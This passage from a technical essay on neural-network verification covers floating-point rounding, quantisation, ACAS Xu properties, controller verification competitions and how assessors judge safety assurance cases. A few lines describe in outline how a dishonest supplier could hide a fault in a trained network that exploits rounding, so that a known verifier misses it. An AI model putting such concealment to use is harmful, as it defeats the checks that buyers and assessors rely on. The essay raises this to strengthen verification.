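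Rounding is therefore unlikely to undermine a single-precision proof with a comfortable margin if the developer trained the network honestly. The proof that the steering network's output never exceeds 1.5 is safe from rounding errors, since the output never exceeds 1. A carmaker that buys a trained network has more reason to worry, because a supplier who knows which verifier the carmaker uses could hide a fault that the verifier would miss.

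### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding can also make a counterexample unreliable. At VNN-COMP 2025, some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers tried the tolerant scoring rule. Kaulen and colleagues had not noticed the problem at earlier competitions, and they suggest research into counterexamples that work across different hardware.

When a counterexample works on one machine but not on another, both results may be right for the machine that produced them. Suppose an input pushes the steering correction just over its limit on vehicle A's graphics processor, but vehicle B's processor rounds the result to just below the limit. Vehicle A has a fault, even if the assessor cannot reproduce it on an office computer. Assessors should therefore replay counterexamples on the deployed hardware and software, and should not dismiss one merely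 because they cannot reproduce it elsewhere.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and a fixed order of operations

One remedy is to replace floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of equal steps, such as thousandths. A 32-bit integer can hold 2^24 + 1 (16,777,217) exactly, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 1 in any order. Addition is exact as long as every result stays within the format's range.

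Multiplication in fixed-point arithmetic still needs rounding, because a thousandth times a thousandth is a millionth. But the error has a known limit, so a verifier can include it in the bounds. Both Szász and colleagues and Jia and Rinard suggest this arithmetic as a way around the floating-point problem. Neither paper estimates how much work it would take a developer, who would have to choose the step size, show that nothing overflows and check that the network is still accurate enough. It looks more practical for a small steering network than for a large image classifier whose internal values vary widely in size.

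A developer who wants to keep floating-point arithmetic can fix the order of operations instead. The program then gives the same output every time, and the verifier can copy its steps. The developer would have to specify the processor, library, precision, rounding mode and batch size, and changing any of them could invalidate the analysis. They might also have to give up faster methods, such as Winograd convolution. According to Jia and Rinard, this algorithm for graphics processors runs faster than the alternatives but has larger rounding errors.

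Szász and colleagues expect practical soundness to depend on strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. They do not provide a verifier that works this way.

### Verifying the program itself

A developer can also write the network as a C program and give it to a software verifier, which can reason about each floating-point operation. This avoids a weakness of the standard file formats. A VNN-LIB file can specify that a network uses 32-bit numbers, but Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX omits other details of how a program carries out the calculation.

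Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. Most tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

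The difficulty arises partly because C does not specify exactly how functions such as the hyperbolic tangent should round their results. The researchers supplied explicit code for these functions, but this made little difference. A framework that required software verification for neural networks today would get few proofs, and assessors would have good reason to doubt some of them.

### Adding a rounding allowance to the proof

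Murray's remedy is to keep the proof about the real-number function and add a limit on how far rounding can move the result. It works for local robustness. Let m(x) be the margin by which the score for the chosen label exceeds the score for another label. If moving the input by a distance d can change the margin by at most L × d, then L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. The label cannot change within distance ε if

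m(x) > Lε

for every other label. With a margin of 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the margin cannot fall below 0.2.

The running program has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses L for the real-number function and subtracts two allowances:

m̂(x) − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m̂(x) is the margin the program computes. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within distance ε. If E₁ + E₂ is 0.05 in the example, the result is 0.15 and the certificate remains valid. If somebody has altered the weights so that E₁ + E₂ is 0.4, the result is −0.2 and the checker does not certify the input.

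The allowances hold for any order of additions, so the developer does not have to fix one. They come from a standard limit on the error in a sum of n products, expressed relative to the combined size of those products:

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

where u is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−11 in half precision. For a unit with 3,072 inputs, the limit is about 0.02% in single precision but about 350% in half precision, which is too large to be useful.

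This method reduces the number of inputs the checker can certify. Murray measured the reduction on six networks running in single precision. The last column gives the results when the checker also runs the network in double precision, which lets it replace some worst-case assumptions with measurements.

| Task | Certified if rounding is ignored | Certified with allowances | With allowances and measurements |
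|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on colour photographs is 27.2 percentage points because their input values are larger relative to the distance that the checker has to certify, and larger values bring larger rounding errors. The size of the network is not the cause, since the 62-class character network has the same architecture and loses only 1.2 points.

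The checker takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of a few seconds to about three minutes. It also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

Murray compared the checker with GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, which can also account for floating-point rounding. With single-precision rounding included, GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its verified results on handwritten digits but only 1.3% on the 47-class characters. Murray's checker kept 99.9% and 98.3% on the same two tasks. The comparison favoured GPUPoly, because Murray counted only part of its rounding error. Neither tool lost any verified results to rounding in double precision, and neither certified any inputs in half precision.

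Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the checker is an unverified Python program. It handles only fully connected networks with ReLU units. The theory assumes standard floating-point behaviour and does not cover fused operations, which combine several steps before rounding, or code tailored to particular hardware. Many neural network chips get their speed from such techniques, so a developer may have to choose between using a faster chip and having a proof that applies to the deployed system.

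### Quantisation, recompilation and retraining

Developers often change a network after verifying it. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights with fewer bits so that the network runs faster or fits on a smaller chip. Suppose a variant of the steering network multiplies each hidden unit by 1.45 before adding them, so its output never exceeds 1.45. The developer proves that the output stays within the limit of 1.5, then rounds the weights to multiples of 0.4. The nearest multiple to 1.45 is 1.6, so the output of the network installed in the vehicle reaches 1.6 at both ends of the input range and exceeds the limit, although the proof is still correct for the original network.

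Retraining changes the weights as well, usually across several layers. Even a small change can invalidate a proof certificate. If retraining raised the original steering network's output weights from 1 to 1.05, the multipliers in the old certificate would no longer make the hidden units cancel, and a checker would reject the certificate. The output could not exceed 1.05, so it would still be within the limit of 1.5, but the developer would need a new certificate to show this.

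Recompiling the program is easier to overlook, because the network file stays the same. A new compiler or library may reorder additions or choose another algorithm. Jia and Rinard compared five ways PyTorch can compute a convolution, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. Given the same weights and images, the five methods usually produced different rounding errors in the first layer. A certificate checker would still accept the old certificate after such a change, since it reads only the network file and the property. The file's hash would also match, so the change would go unrecorded unless the record included the software running the network.

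| Change | Is the network file different? | Does the old proof about the real-number function apply? | What the developer needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compiler, library, processor or batch size | No | Yes | Show that the rounding allowance covers the new program |
| Quantised weights | Yes | No | Verify the quantised network and its arithmetic |
| Retrained weights | Yes | No | Verify the new network |

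Under a similar rule in DO-333, a developer of conventional software who proves a property of source code must also show that compilation preserves it. An assurance framework for neural networks could extend this rule to the libraries and processor settings that determine how the network runs.

### Reusing an earlier proof

Verifying a network again after every update can take a lot of computation. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called IVAN that records how the verifier split the original problem into cases and which splits helped, then uses that record as a starting point for verifying the updated network.

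Interval arithmetic needed three analyses of the small steering network, one of the whole input range and one of each half after the split at x = 0. If retraining raises the output weights to 1.05, the same split still works, so a tool that has saved it can go straight to the two halves. In a larger example from Ugare and colleagues, a search from scratch needs nine analyses. Starting from the old cases reduces this to five, and also removing unhelpful splits reduces it to three.

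On image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch, and on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks it was 3.8 times as fast. The method works best after small changes such as quantisation. Ugare and colleagues prove that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the verifier needs the same splits as before.

With IVAN, the verifier still has to establish the property for every case on the new network, so an assessor can treat the result as a new proof. The updated network must have the same architecture as the old one, which rules out changes such as adding a layer. The speed-up does not narrow the gap between the real-number function and the program.

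*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a different kind of reuse. When a verifier finds that a combination of cases is impossible, the method saves that fact and uses it again when checking closely related properties of the same network. This could help the steering network's developer prove the limit for several input ranges, but the saved facts would not carry over after retraining.

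### Whether naming a tool would help

Prescribing a verifier would not solve these problems if developers could still run the network in any environment. In the experiments by Szász and colleagues, a network with a hidden fault could have passed whichever of the ten configurations a framework prescribed. Prescribing one might even make deception easier, because a dishonest supplier would know in advance which tool to target.

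Two honest developers could have a similar problem. Suppose the framework names a verifier and its settings, and vehicles A and B use the same network file and specification. Their proofs are identical, but vehicle A processes one camera image at a time on an ordinary processor, while vehicle B processes ten at a time on a graphics processor. Their programs may add numbers in different orders and give different outputs near the limit, and the proofs would not reflect this difference.

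A framework could instead fix the precision, libraries, processor and batch size for each deployment, and require new evidence when any of them changes. This suits a steering controller that changes once a year better than a system that receives new software every week. Alternatively, the framework could let the environment vary within stated limits and require an allowance for rounding error that covers every permitted environment. If rounding could move the steering network's output by at most 0.001 in any of these environments, the developer would have to prove a limit of 1.499 to guarantee a limit of 1.5 in deployment. Any sound verifier could supply that proof, but the developer would still need separate evidence that rounding moves the output by no more than 0.001.

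## Whether two deployments prove the same property

Two developers can run the same verifier with the same settings on the same hardware and still prove different properties, because each chooses which property to prove. This choice can matter more than the choice of tool. The two leading tools at VNN-COMP 2026 solved almost the same share of the regular problems, so replacing one with the other would have changed few results. But in an early experiment on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, halving one number in the specification raised the share of inputs proven robust from 60% to 100%.

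### What "90% verified" means

Developers often report local robustness as the share of a test set around which they could prove it. For a test set S, that share is

V = (number of x₀ in S with a proof that ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)) / (number of x₀ in S)

The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance ‖x − x₀‖, how large to make the radius δ, and which inputs to put in S. A report of "90% verified" means little without these details.

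The ACAS Xu experiment comes from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name. *Reluplex* tested one network for robustness around five arbitrary points. With a radius of δ = 0.05, the network was robust at three points and had counterexamples near the other two. With δ = 0.025, it was robust at all five. Five points are too few to judge the network, but for any network, reducing the radius can never make the property harder to satisfy.

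The meaning of a radius also depends on how the inputs are scaled. The inputs to ACAS Xu include a distance in feet and angles in radians. In those units, δ = 0.05 would let the distance change by less than an inch and the angles by almost 3 degrees. A developer can fix this by dividing each input by the width of its range. The distance range is 60,760 feet, so δ = 0.05 would then allow a change of about 3,000 feet. Another developer who divided by half that range would allow only about 1,500 feet but could still report the same δ.

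Two common distance measures are the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single input, and the Euclidean norm, which is the straight-line distance. Suppose a classifier with two inputs changes its decision when their combined increase exceeds 0.15, and the distance limit δ is 0.1. Under the maximum norm, both inputs can rise by 0.1, a total of 0.2, so the classifier is not robust. Under the Euclidean norm, the total increase is at most 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141, so the classifier is robust. The difference is much larger for images. If each of an image's 3,072 inputs changes by δ, the maximum-norm distance is δ but the Euclidean distance is about 55δ.

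The percentage depends on which test images are counted, even when the proofs are the same. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the developer proves robustness around 810 of those, the result is 90% of the correctly labelled images but 81% of the whole set. The formula also compares N(x) with N(x₀) instead of with the true label, so a developer could count images that the network consistently mislabels.

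Competition benchmarks make percentages even harder to interpret, because their designers choose inputs that challenge the verifiers. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, excludes most images with findable counterexamples and, as Kaulen and colleagues report, images that a basic method could already verify. Suppose an attack finds counterexamples for 300 of 1,000 images, a basic method verifies 500, and a tool verifies 180 of the remaining 200. The tool scores 90% on the benchmark, but the network is provably robust around only 68% of the images. The two networks in the actual benchmark classified only about 60% of images correctly.

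The kind of change varies too. One benchmark in the same competition alters anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixels of an image. Another moves a camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Developers could describe proofs on either benchmark as proofs of robustness, but a proof that covers only such small camera movements would be little help to someone whose robot shakes as it crosses a room.

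### ACAS Xu as a shared specification

Researchers can avoid many of these differences by agreeing on the properties in advance, as they did for ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu networks are an early prototype meant to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

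Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the one with the lowest score is selected.

In words, the third of the ten standard properties is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As a formula, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it is

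1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⇒ score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the five scores

*Reluplex* reports proofs for all 42 networks on which the researchers tested this property. Any two verifiers that accept the formula have to prove the same thing, so the formula is a good basis for comparing tools, but a much weaker one for judging whether an aircraft is safe.

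The formula does not require the turn to be in a sensible direction, or the next advisory to agree with it. The timing is a bigger problem, because the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. The strongest advisory turns the aircraft by 3 degrees per second, which moves it only about 22 feet sideways in that time.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet when the aircraft have no vertical separation. If the intruder flies straight at the same altitude, the two aircraft will pass within 200 feet of each other in every encounter the third property covers, even allowing for the small angles in the formula. The network can satisfy the property without preventing any near collisions.

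The fifth property has a similar limit. As described in words, it requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. But the formula covers only intruders between 250 and 400 feet away, with τ = 0, so the aircraft are already in a near mid-air collision by Bak and Tran's definition. Checking these properties can still show whether the networks give consistent advice, one of the aims in *Reluplex*, but an assessor who read only the verbal descriptions could easily expect the proofs to show more.

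Researchers have also changed the scope of the properties. The original experiments applied the second property to 36 networks and the third and fourth to 42 each, for a total of 171 checks. VNN-COMP applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Six of the 15 additional checks apply the third and fourth properties to networks for aircraft that will keep their vertical separation for another 60 seconds or more, where "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. A developer who claims to have checked "the ten ACAS Xu properties" could therefore mean either set of checks.

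Even the descriptions of the networks differ. The sixth value of τ is 40 seconds in *Reluplex* and 50 in Bak and Tran. One of them may be a misprint, but a verifier would not detect it, because τ selects the network and is not one of the network's inputs.

A violation can also reflect a fault in either the property or the network. The second property failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The eighth property failed on the only network it was checked on, and the counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy with the lookup table. The developers planned to correct this discrepancy by retraining.

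### From a requirement to a property

ACAS Xu is a difficult case because a requirement about aircraft is expressed as a property of five numbers. The documentation for CAISAR, a verification platform, lists a requirement that the system never output an advisory that may result in a collision. The first property it gives is that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 when a much slower intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away. The score has no physical unit, and no collision is imminent at that distance.

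To connect a property to the requirement, the developer has to show how the sensors turn the physical situation into inputs, how the vehicle turns outputs into movement, and why that movement leads to an acceptable outcome. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when developers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. They recommend that the interface between components specify units, coordinate systems, time limits, uncertainty and what happens when a reading is ambiguous.

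Since VNN-LIB files leave out the physical meaning of their variables, an assessor needs the interface description to tell whether two identical files state the same requirement. Different files may also state the same requirement if the sensors use different scales.

Sometimes the property covers situations that cannot occur. One VNN-COMP benchmark disturbs the electricity demand given as input to a network that plans the operation of a power grid. Its designers acknowledge that the disturbance does not exactly match physical laws. A proof over such inputs is still valid, but a counterexample may not correspond to any real grid.

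### Filters for language models

Language widens the gap because a verifier cannot work directly with the meaning of a sentence. The report by Kaulen and colleagues includes the safeNLP benchmark, which concerns two small networks that could filter what reaches a larger language system. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions.

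The safeNLP benchmark starts with a sentence that the filter should recognise and generates variants with the same meaning. Some variants change letters or words, and a language model rewrites others completely. Another model, Sentence-BERT, then turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers called an embedding. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains all these embeddings.

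Suppose that embeddings have only two entries and that three variants of a sentence have the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first entry and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. A developer who never generated the third variant would get a box only a quarter as wide in the first entry. The proof would be easier, but it would not cover the third variant, which a user might still type. The larger box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, and a counterexample at one of them would not necessarily matter.

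Earlier researchers had used different datasets, embeddings, ways of changing sentences and training methods. According to the safeNLP team, this "made it difficult to compare or audit the results". They responded with a modular program in which each of these steps is explicit and replaceable.

A framework that named the verifier would not remove those differences. The two filters' results would be comparable only if their developers used the same sentences, the same method of generating variants and the same embedding model, or explained how their choices differed. The developers would also have to keep the embedding model unchanged after deployment, because the proof covers only the small network that comes after it.

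### Verifying a network in a control loop

For a controller, developers can narrow the gap by verifying the network together with the vehicle. They need equations for how the vehicle moves, a set of possible starting states, and a time limit.

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted initial state.
2. Compute all the commands that the network could give for states in that set.
3. Compute all the states the vehicle could reach by following those commands until the network runs again.
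4. Check whether the new set contains an unsafe state, then return to step 2 with that set until the time limit.

Suppose the small steering network has one changed sign, so that y = h1 − h2. Its output now equals its input, the vehicle's drift x. If each command corrects half the drift, the next value is

x_next = x − 0.5y

Because y equals x, the drift halves at every step. Interval arithmetic loses this connection, so it produces a much wider set.

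| Step | True range of x | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

Each step halves the width of the true range but multiplies the width of the computed range by 1.5. After ten steps, the widths are about 0.0002 and 11.5. The vehicle is almost perfectly centred, but the tool can no longer rule out that it has left the road. Tools for control loops therefore track how the states and commands depend on each other, or split the starting set into smaller pieces.

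Bak and Tran instead worked backward from near collisions in ACAS Xu. They divided all the near-collision states into small pieces and computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advisory that led to the near collision. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In that second case, the aircraft can start outside the system's range, follow every advisory and still nearly collide.

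Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks to keep the number of cases finite. Where they could not prove the rounded system safe, they used finer rounding until they found collisions in the original system as well. Their assumptions favoured the networks: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Years of proofs about single advisories had not established that the prototype avoided collisions.

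### The 2026 results for neural network controllers

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for controllers of this kind. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks, including a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft and a car that must keep its distance when the car ahead brakes. Some benchmarks have several versions, which the table counts separately.

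| Tool | Versions reported | Verified | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Whenever two of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach reached a verdict on the same version of a problem, they agreed. Changing the problem had a larger effect than changing the tool, as a benchmark on vertical collision avoidance shows. Tools must determine whether an aircraft stays at least 100 feet above or below an intruder over ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within certain limits. Because some tools cannot efficiently consider every choice, the organisers also let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

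For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, both CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the property with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the worst one. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration and also reported "verified". That result is correct for a pilot who chooses the middle acceleration, but an assessor who saw only that result would miss the violation.

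immrax disagreed with the other three tools on a pendulum benchmark because it analysed a different controller. In the benchmark, the network gives a command and the system holds it for 0.05 seconds. immrax can only handle a network that updates its command continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum enters the safe region too late. Sasaki and colleagues attribute a second disagreement, on attitude control, to the same cause, although their report lists immrax's result there as a violation in one place and a proof in another.

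The tools' teams also reported partial success differently. CORA's team reduced the balancing pole's starting range to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set (0.4⁴), and listed the result as "verified" with an asterisk. JuliaReach's team proved the docking spacecraft safe for half the original range of speeds in each of two directions, a quarter of the original set, but listed the result as "unknown". Anyone comparing the two tables would therefore rank a proof that covers less than 3% of its original set above one that covers 25%.

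Controllers' labels can also mislead. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the "less robust" controller for a double pendulum and found violations for the "more robust" one. The organisers judge the "more robust" controller against tighter limits, so these results do not show that it is worse.

The choice of tool still affects the result. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to verify the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, and JuliaReach could not verify it for the full starting set. No tool solved the docking problem as stated. The controllers in the competition have at most about 1,000 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues note that the specifications are still written in plain text. They suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB for control loops, which would make changes to the starting set or the timing easier to spot.

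### Systems that need several kinds of proof

No single formal language describes every part of a robot well. *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, a case study by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues at the 2021 NASA Formal Methods symposium, divided the work on an inspection rover among several tools. FRET translated requirements from restricted English into temporal logic, which describes how behaviour develops over time. CoCoSim checked models of the rover's components against formal contracts, and Event-B supported proofs about more detailed models. AdvoCATE, an assurance case tool, connected the results to safety claims. Even when an assurance case joins the proofs, the assessor still has to check that the different models describe the same rover.

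*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can also combine proofs with tests and supplier guarantees. Its example is an automatic braking system in which a perception component estimates the distance to the car in front, a control component decides when to brake, and an actuator slows the car. Each component has a contract, consisting of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The engineer can prove in Lean that a component meets its contract, or that the contracts together imply the safety requirement.

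The perception component takes the median of three distance estimates, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's supplier does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses a neural network and has no guarantee. When both suppliers' conditions hold, at least two of the three estimates are within the permitted error e of the true distance d. The median must then lie between d − e and d + e however wrong the camera is, so this bound can be proved for the system without verifying the neural network.

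For all other conditions, the engineer tests the component in simulation. Suppose the suppliers' conditions hold for 70% of driving, and 10,000 random tests under the remaining conditions produce no failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate under those remaining conditions is below 0.03%. If the suppliers' guarantees are true, the overall rate is then below 0.3 × 0.03%, or 0.009%. Spreading the same number of tests over all driving would only have shown that the overall rate is below 0.03%. In their two case studies, Vin and colleagues also got stronger results than they could by testing each system as a whole with the same computing budget.

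ScenicProver records which evidence supports each guarantee, so an assessor can see that the figure depends on the radar's supplier. If the developer changes one component and the new version meets the same contract, only the evidence about that component needs replacing.

### Operating domains, monitors and new sites

The risk can differ between two sites that use the same software and proof. The 0.009% limit applies only where the suppliers' conditions hold for at least 70% of driving. At a site where snow or narrow vehicles reduce that share to 20%, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.03%, or 0.024%. Even this higher limit assumes that the 10,000 tests included enough snow of the kind that falls there.

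A contract's assumptions should therefore appear in the description of the operating domain. An operator who reads only "suitable for public roads" would not learn that the laser's guarantee excludes snow. Zheng and colleagues recommend recording assumptions about sensor quality, the environment and delays alongside the operating domain, and updating them as the system changes.

A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions during operation. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues include in their proposal, a learned controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour or broken constraints. If the monitor detects a problem, it switches control to a simpler, verified controller.

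The handover has to finish before the drift leaves the range the steering proof covers. Suppose the proof covers drifts from −1 to 1, the drift can grow by 0.4 per second, and the backup controller needs half a second to take over. The monitor must act when the drift reaches 0.8 in either direction, because it could grow by another 0.2 during the handover. A site with stronger crosswinds would need a lower threshold.

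Clipping the sensor reading to the range from −1 to 1 is a poor substitute for a monitor. It keeps the network's input within the range the proof covers, so the proven limit on the output still holds. But if the vehicle has drifted to 1.5, the network receives 1 and responds to the wrong position, and a proof about the whole control loop no longer applies.

Some assumptions are harder to monitor than others.

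| Assumption | What a monitor can do | What might differ at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| The drift stays within the proved range | Compare each reading with the limit | Stronger crosswinds or sharper bends |
| The sensors are accurate enough | Compare sensors with each other, although they may share an error | Snow, dust or narrower vehicles |
| The vehicle responds as the model predicts | Compare predicted and measured movement | Heavier loads, other tyres or a slippery surface |

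The last assumption can decide whether a control loop is safe. In the drift example, each command corrects half the drift. In general, if the vehicle corrects a fraction g of it, then

x_next = (1 − g)x

Suppose another vehicle uses the same network but steers much more sharply, with g = 2.2. A drift of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, so the vehicle swings further from the centre each time. Every proof about the network alone is still valid, including the proof that its output stays between −1 and 1 when its input does.

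A proof transfers to a new site if the site's conditions all lie within the proof's assumptions. Developers who expect to use a system at several sites can prove the property in advance for a range of vehicles. If g lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the drift after each step is at most 70% of what it was before, so a single proof covers every vehicle in that range. The developer then has to measure g at each new site, which takes less work than a new proof.

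## Whether assessors can compare assurance cases built on different evidence

Even when a proof fits its site, an assessor who did not produce it still has to find it convincing. The assessor reads it as part of an assurance case that also includes test reports, supplier guarantees and measurements from the site. Two cases that use the same formulas can still be hard to compare, because their developers have argued differently about what the formulas leave out.

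### Where a proof fits in the argument

Suppose the developer of vehicle A wants to argue that the steering correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe it, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Black-headed arrows connect a claim to its support, and white-headed arrows connect it to its context. In words, the diagram could contain:

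- Goal 1: In vehicle A's operating domain, the steering correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees.
- Context: The description of the operating domain, and the software build in the vehicle.
- Strategy: Argue from a property of the network file, then show that the property and the file represent the vehicle.
- Goal 2: The property "y ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]" expresses the requirement. Solution: a review by the steering engineers, who confirm that the hardware applies y in degrees.
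- Goal 3: The network file satisfies the property. Solution: the verifier's result.
- Goal 4, which supports goal 3: The verifier's result is correct. Solution: a proof certificate that an independent checker has accepted.
- Goal 5: The program in the vehicle computes the same function as the file, apart from rounding errors too small to break the limit. Solution: a matching hash and a rounding analysis.
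- Goal 6: Whenever the network is steering, x lies in [−1, 1]. Solution: measurements from the site, and tests of the monitor that hands over control.

Goal 1 follows only if goals 2, 3, 5 and 6 are all true, and goal 3 is the only one of the four that a verifier can establish. A better verifier therefore adds less to the case than one might expect. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four, the chance that all of them are true is at least

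1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%

Making goal 3 certain raises this minimum only to 85%. The other three goals depend on engineers, sensors and installation records, and two developers who use the same verifier can support them very differently.

GSN also has an extension for recording objections, called defeaters. A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a test drive that produced a correction of 1.6 degrees. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim. If the supplier discovers a bug in the certificate checker, goal 3 may still be true, but the assessor has less reason to believe it. An assessor comparing two cases can learn a lot from the objections each developer recorded and how the developer answered them. If a case records no objections, the developer may never have looked for any.

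### How assessors review a case

Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage review in the GSN standard. The assessor works out what the argument is, checks that it follows the notation's rules, checks that it has enough detail to judge, and then tries to defeat it.

The first stage can take most of the time. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Assessors who have to find the argument in so much material may comment on its presentation instead of its reasoning. They also know the system less well than its developers, who may leave out facts they consider obvious.

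Reviewers can accept a safety case that has serious gaps. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, had accepted the aircraft's safety case even though it left around 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

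Disasters like this show that assessors can miss serious faults, but they don't show how often two competent assessors would disagree. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, who relied mostly on peer review, on searching for defeaters and on checklists. Their concerns about formal methods of assessing confidence included subjectivity. The study did not have assessors judge the same case separately, so it gives no rate of agreement. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two verdicts comes from the cases and how much from the assessors.

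Measuring agreement takes some care, because a high percentage can mean very little. Suppose two assessors independently review the same 100 cases, each accepts 90, and they reach the same verdict on 84. If they had chosen which 90 to accept at random, they would still agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the cases on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

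(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

These two assessors agree on 84% of cases, yet they hardly agree at all about which cases to reject.

Engineers can also disagree before anyone chooses a verifier. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, the most demanding. For a hazard with the highest ratings for severity and frequency, the level is D if drivers could rarely control it, C if they normally could, and B if nearly all of them could. Two engineers whose control ratings for the same steering fault differ by one step will therefore ask for different amounts of evidence.

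Language models may make reviews more consistent, since every case can go through the same questions, but a consistent reviewer can also repeat the same mistake in every case. Yu and colleagues wrote review criteria as logical rules, turned them into prompts and tried four models on cases from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, followed by GPT-4.1. Some reviews contained invented problems or advice too general to use, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. AI companies have since replaced all four models with much stronger ones, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

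### Argument patterns, SACM and Assurance 2.0

The simplest way to make assurance cases more alike is to give developers a pattern, an argument with gaps to fill in. AMLAS has a pattern for each stage of developing a learned component. Patterns help an assessor find the same claim in the same place in each case, but they don't ensure that two developers fill the gaps with equally strong evidence.

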